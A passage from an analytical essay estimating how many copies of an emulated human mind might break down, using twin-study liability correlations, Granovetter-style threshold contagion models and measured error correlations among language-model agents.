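The calculation assumes that the number of copies that fall ill is unrelated to when they fall ill, which may be wrong. Zhan and colleagues note that earlier evidence appeared to link younger onset with higher genetic liability. If that link is real, the templates that lose the most copies may also lose them soonest, leaving the firm less time to detect the problem.

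### Step 4: contagion

The estimate so far assumes that no copy's breakdown causes another's. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) offers a simple way to add contagion. A person's threshold is the share of a group that must already be doing something before that person joins in. Granovetter's main example is a riot, which people choose to join, but the same model can describe a disease if the threshold is the number of infected people someone must meet before catching it.

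If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, nobody joins the first person, so this small change to the crowd reduces the number of rioters from 100 to one.

In general, let *r*(*t*) be the share of the group that has joined by time *t*, where this *r* is unrelated to the liability correlation, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

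*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

and the spread stops when *r* no longer changes.

If a million copies have exactly the same threshold, *F* jumps from 0 to 1 at that threshold, so contagion either does nothing or reaches everyone. Suppose each copy breaks down when it learns that 1% of the others have. If 9,999 copies have broken down for other reasons, the rest stay well, but a 10,000th breakdown causes all the others to follow.

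The outcome could therefore depend on how long broken copies stay visible. If the firm took a subjective month to remove each one, the template that loses 217 copies on its worst subjective day would have about 6,500 broken copies at their desks, which is below the threshold. If the firm took two subjective months, or 86 minutes of outside time, there would be about 13,000, and every copy would break down.

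Mixed thresholds can produce partial outbreaks. In another of Granovetter's examples, 100 people have thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people riot if the standard deviation is just under 12.2, and nearly everyone does if it is just above. As the standard deviation rises further, the number of rioters falls toward 50.

Variety can make contagion worse. If all the copies had a threshold of 25% and none broke down on its own, nothing would spread. Letting them lead separate lives might give a few copies thresholds close to zero, and those few could start an outbreak that reached the others. Even more variety would help, because some copies would become very hard to influence.

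A fixed threshold is also too neat for a mind. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replace it with a probability that rises smoothly as more of the group joins in, and they let people drop out again. If *T* is the threshold and *L* is the share of the group that has joined, both in percent, a person joins with probability

1/(1 + e^(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

where a lower *m* means more random behaviour. Suppose every copy has a threshold of 25%. With *m* at 0.2, the number broken down settles at about 0.8%, or 8,000 copies. With *m* at 0.1, it goes from 8% in the first round to 15%, 27%, 54%, 95% and then almost 100%, although no outside event started it. Macy and Evtushenko found that such spontaneous outbreaks are more likely in large groups, which have more chances for somebody to act out of turn.

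Contagion also undermines the assumption in Step 2 that copies of a given template break down independently. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures how often AI agents are right or wrong together after allowing for how hard each question is. On multiple-choice tests, the remaining correlation was 0.49 to 0.74 when agents debated their answers, compared with 0.04 in a comparison condition with noise. Debate may also fail to correct a shared weakness. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, three rounds of debate reduced disagreement within teams by 93% but left the instances' shared error almost unchanged.

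### How much the assumptions matter

The most obvious objection is that correlations between twins may not apply to copies. Even for twins, the figure of 0.8 is approximate. *Transdiagnostic Neurocognitive Endophenotypes for Schizophrenia, Bipolar I Disorder*, an analysis of twins and siblings, uses 0.84 for schizophrenia and checks its results with 0.78. *Detection of Morphological Abnormalities in Schizophrenia* warns that identical twins may be alike partly because of disturbances they shared in the womb. Copies would share those effects and everything else from before the scan.

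Copies might therefore have a liability correlation above 0.8, or a lower one if their later lives differed more than twins' lives do. At a correlation of 0.9, 950,000 copies of the template 3 standard deviations worse than average would break down, and still no copies of an average template. At 0.4, about 290,000 copies of the first template and 1,300 of the second would break down. With a lower correlation, fewer copies break down in the worst case, but more templates have some copies that do.

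The 1% risk is just as uncertain. It covers one illness in ordinary human life, while a breakdown as defined here could take many forms, and an imperfect emulator could cause new ones. If *p* were 10%, even an average template would lose about 2,100 copies.

Differences between the copies' lives would widen the spread in timing, although the twin figures already include some of this effect, because twins also lead separate lives before they fall ill. If these differences doubled the standard deviation to 8 subjective years, the busiest outside day would have 14% of the breakdowns instead of 27%. But copies start out more alike than twins, so the spread could also be narrower. With a standard deviation of one subjective year, 83% of the breakdowns would fall on the busiest outside day. If an exact counter in the emulator caused the breakdowns, there would be almost no spread.

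Nobody has measured *ρ* for the breakdowns of copied minds. The nearest measurements concern wrong answers from language models, and they vary widely. Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.68 between instances of the same model (0.59 to 0.83 across four model families) and 0.40 between different models. For one model, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54 when they increased the randomness in its choice of words. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues found that a related measure of how consistently agents performed across repeated runs ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on one set of tasks. In the formula from Step 1, that range would give a standard deviation of 54,000 to 87,000 copies. Even an exact value would leave the firm unsure how many of its own copies would fail, because *ρ* describes what happens across many possible templates and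 the firm has only one.

The template's vulnerability affects the estimate most. The expected number of breakdowns rises from 0.1 with an average template to 788,000 with one 3 standard deviations more vulnerable, a factor of almost eight million. Running the copies at 10,000 times human speed instead of 100 raises the share in the busiest outside day by a factor of about 36. Contagion could turn a few hundred breakdowns into a million, but in this model it usually starts only after some copies have broken down, and that number depends mainly on the template.
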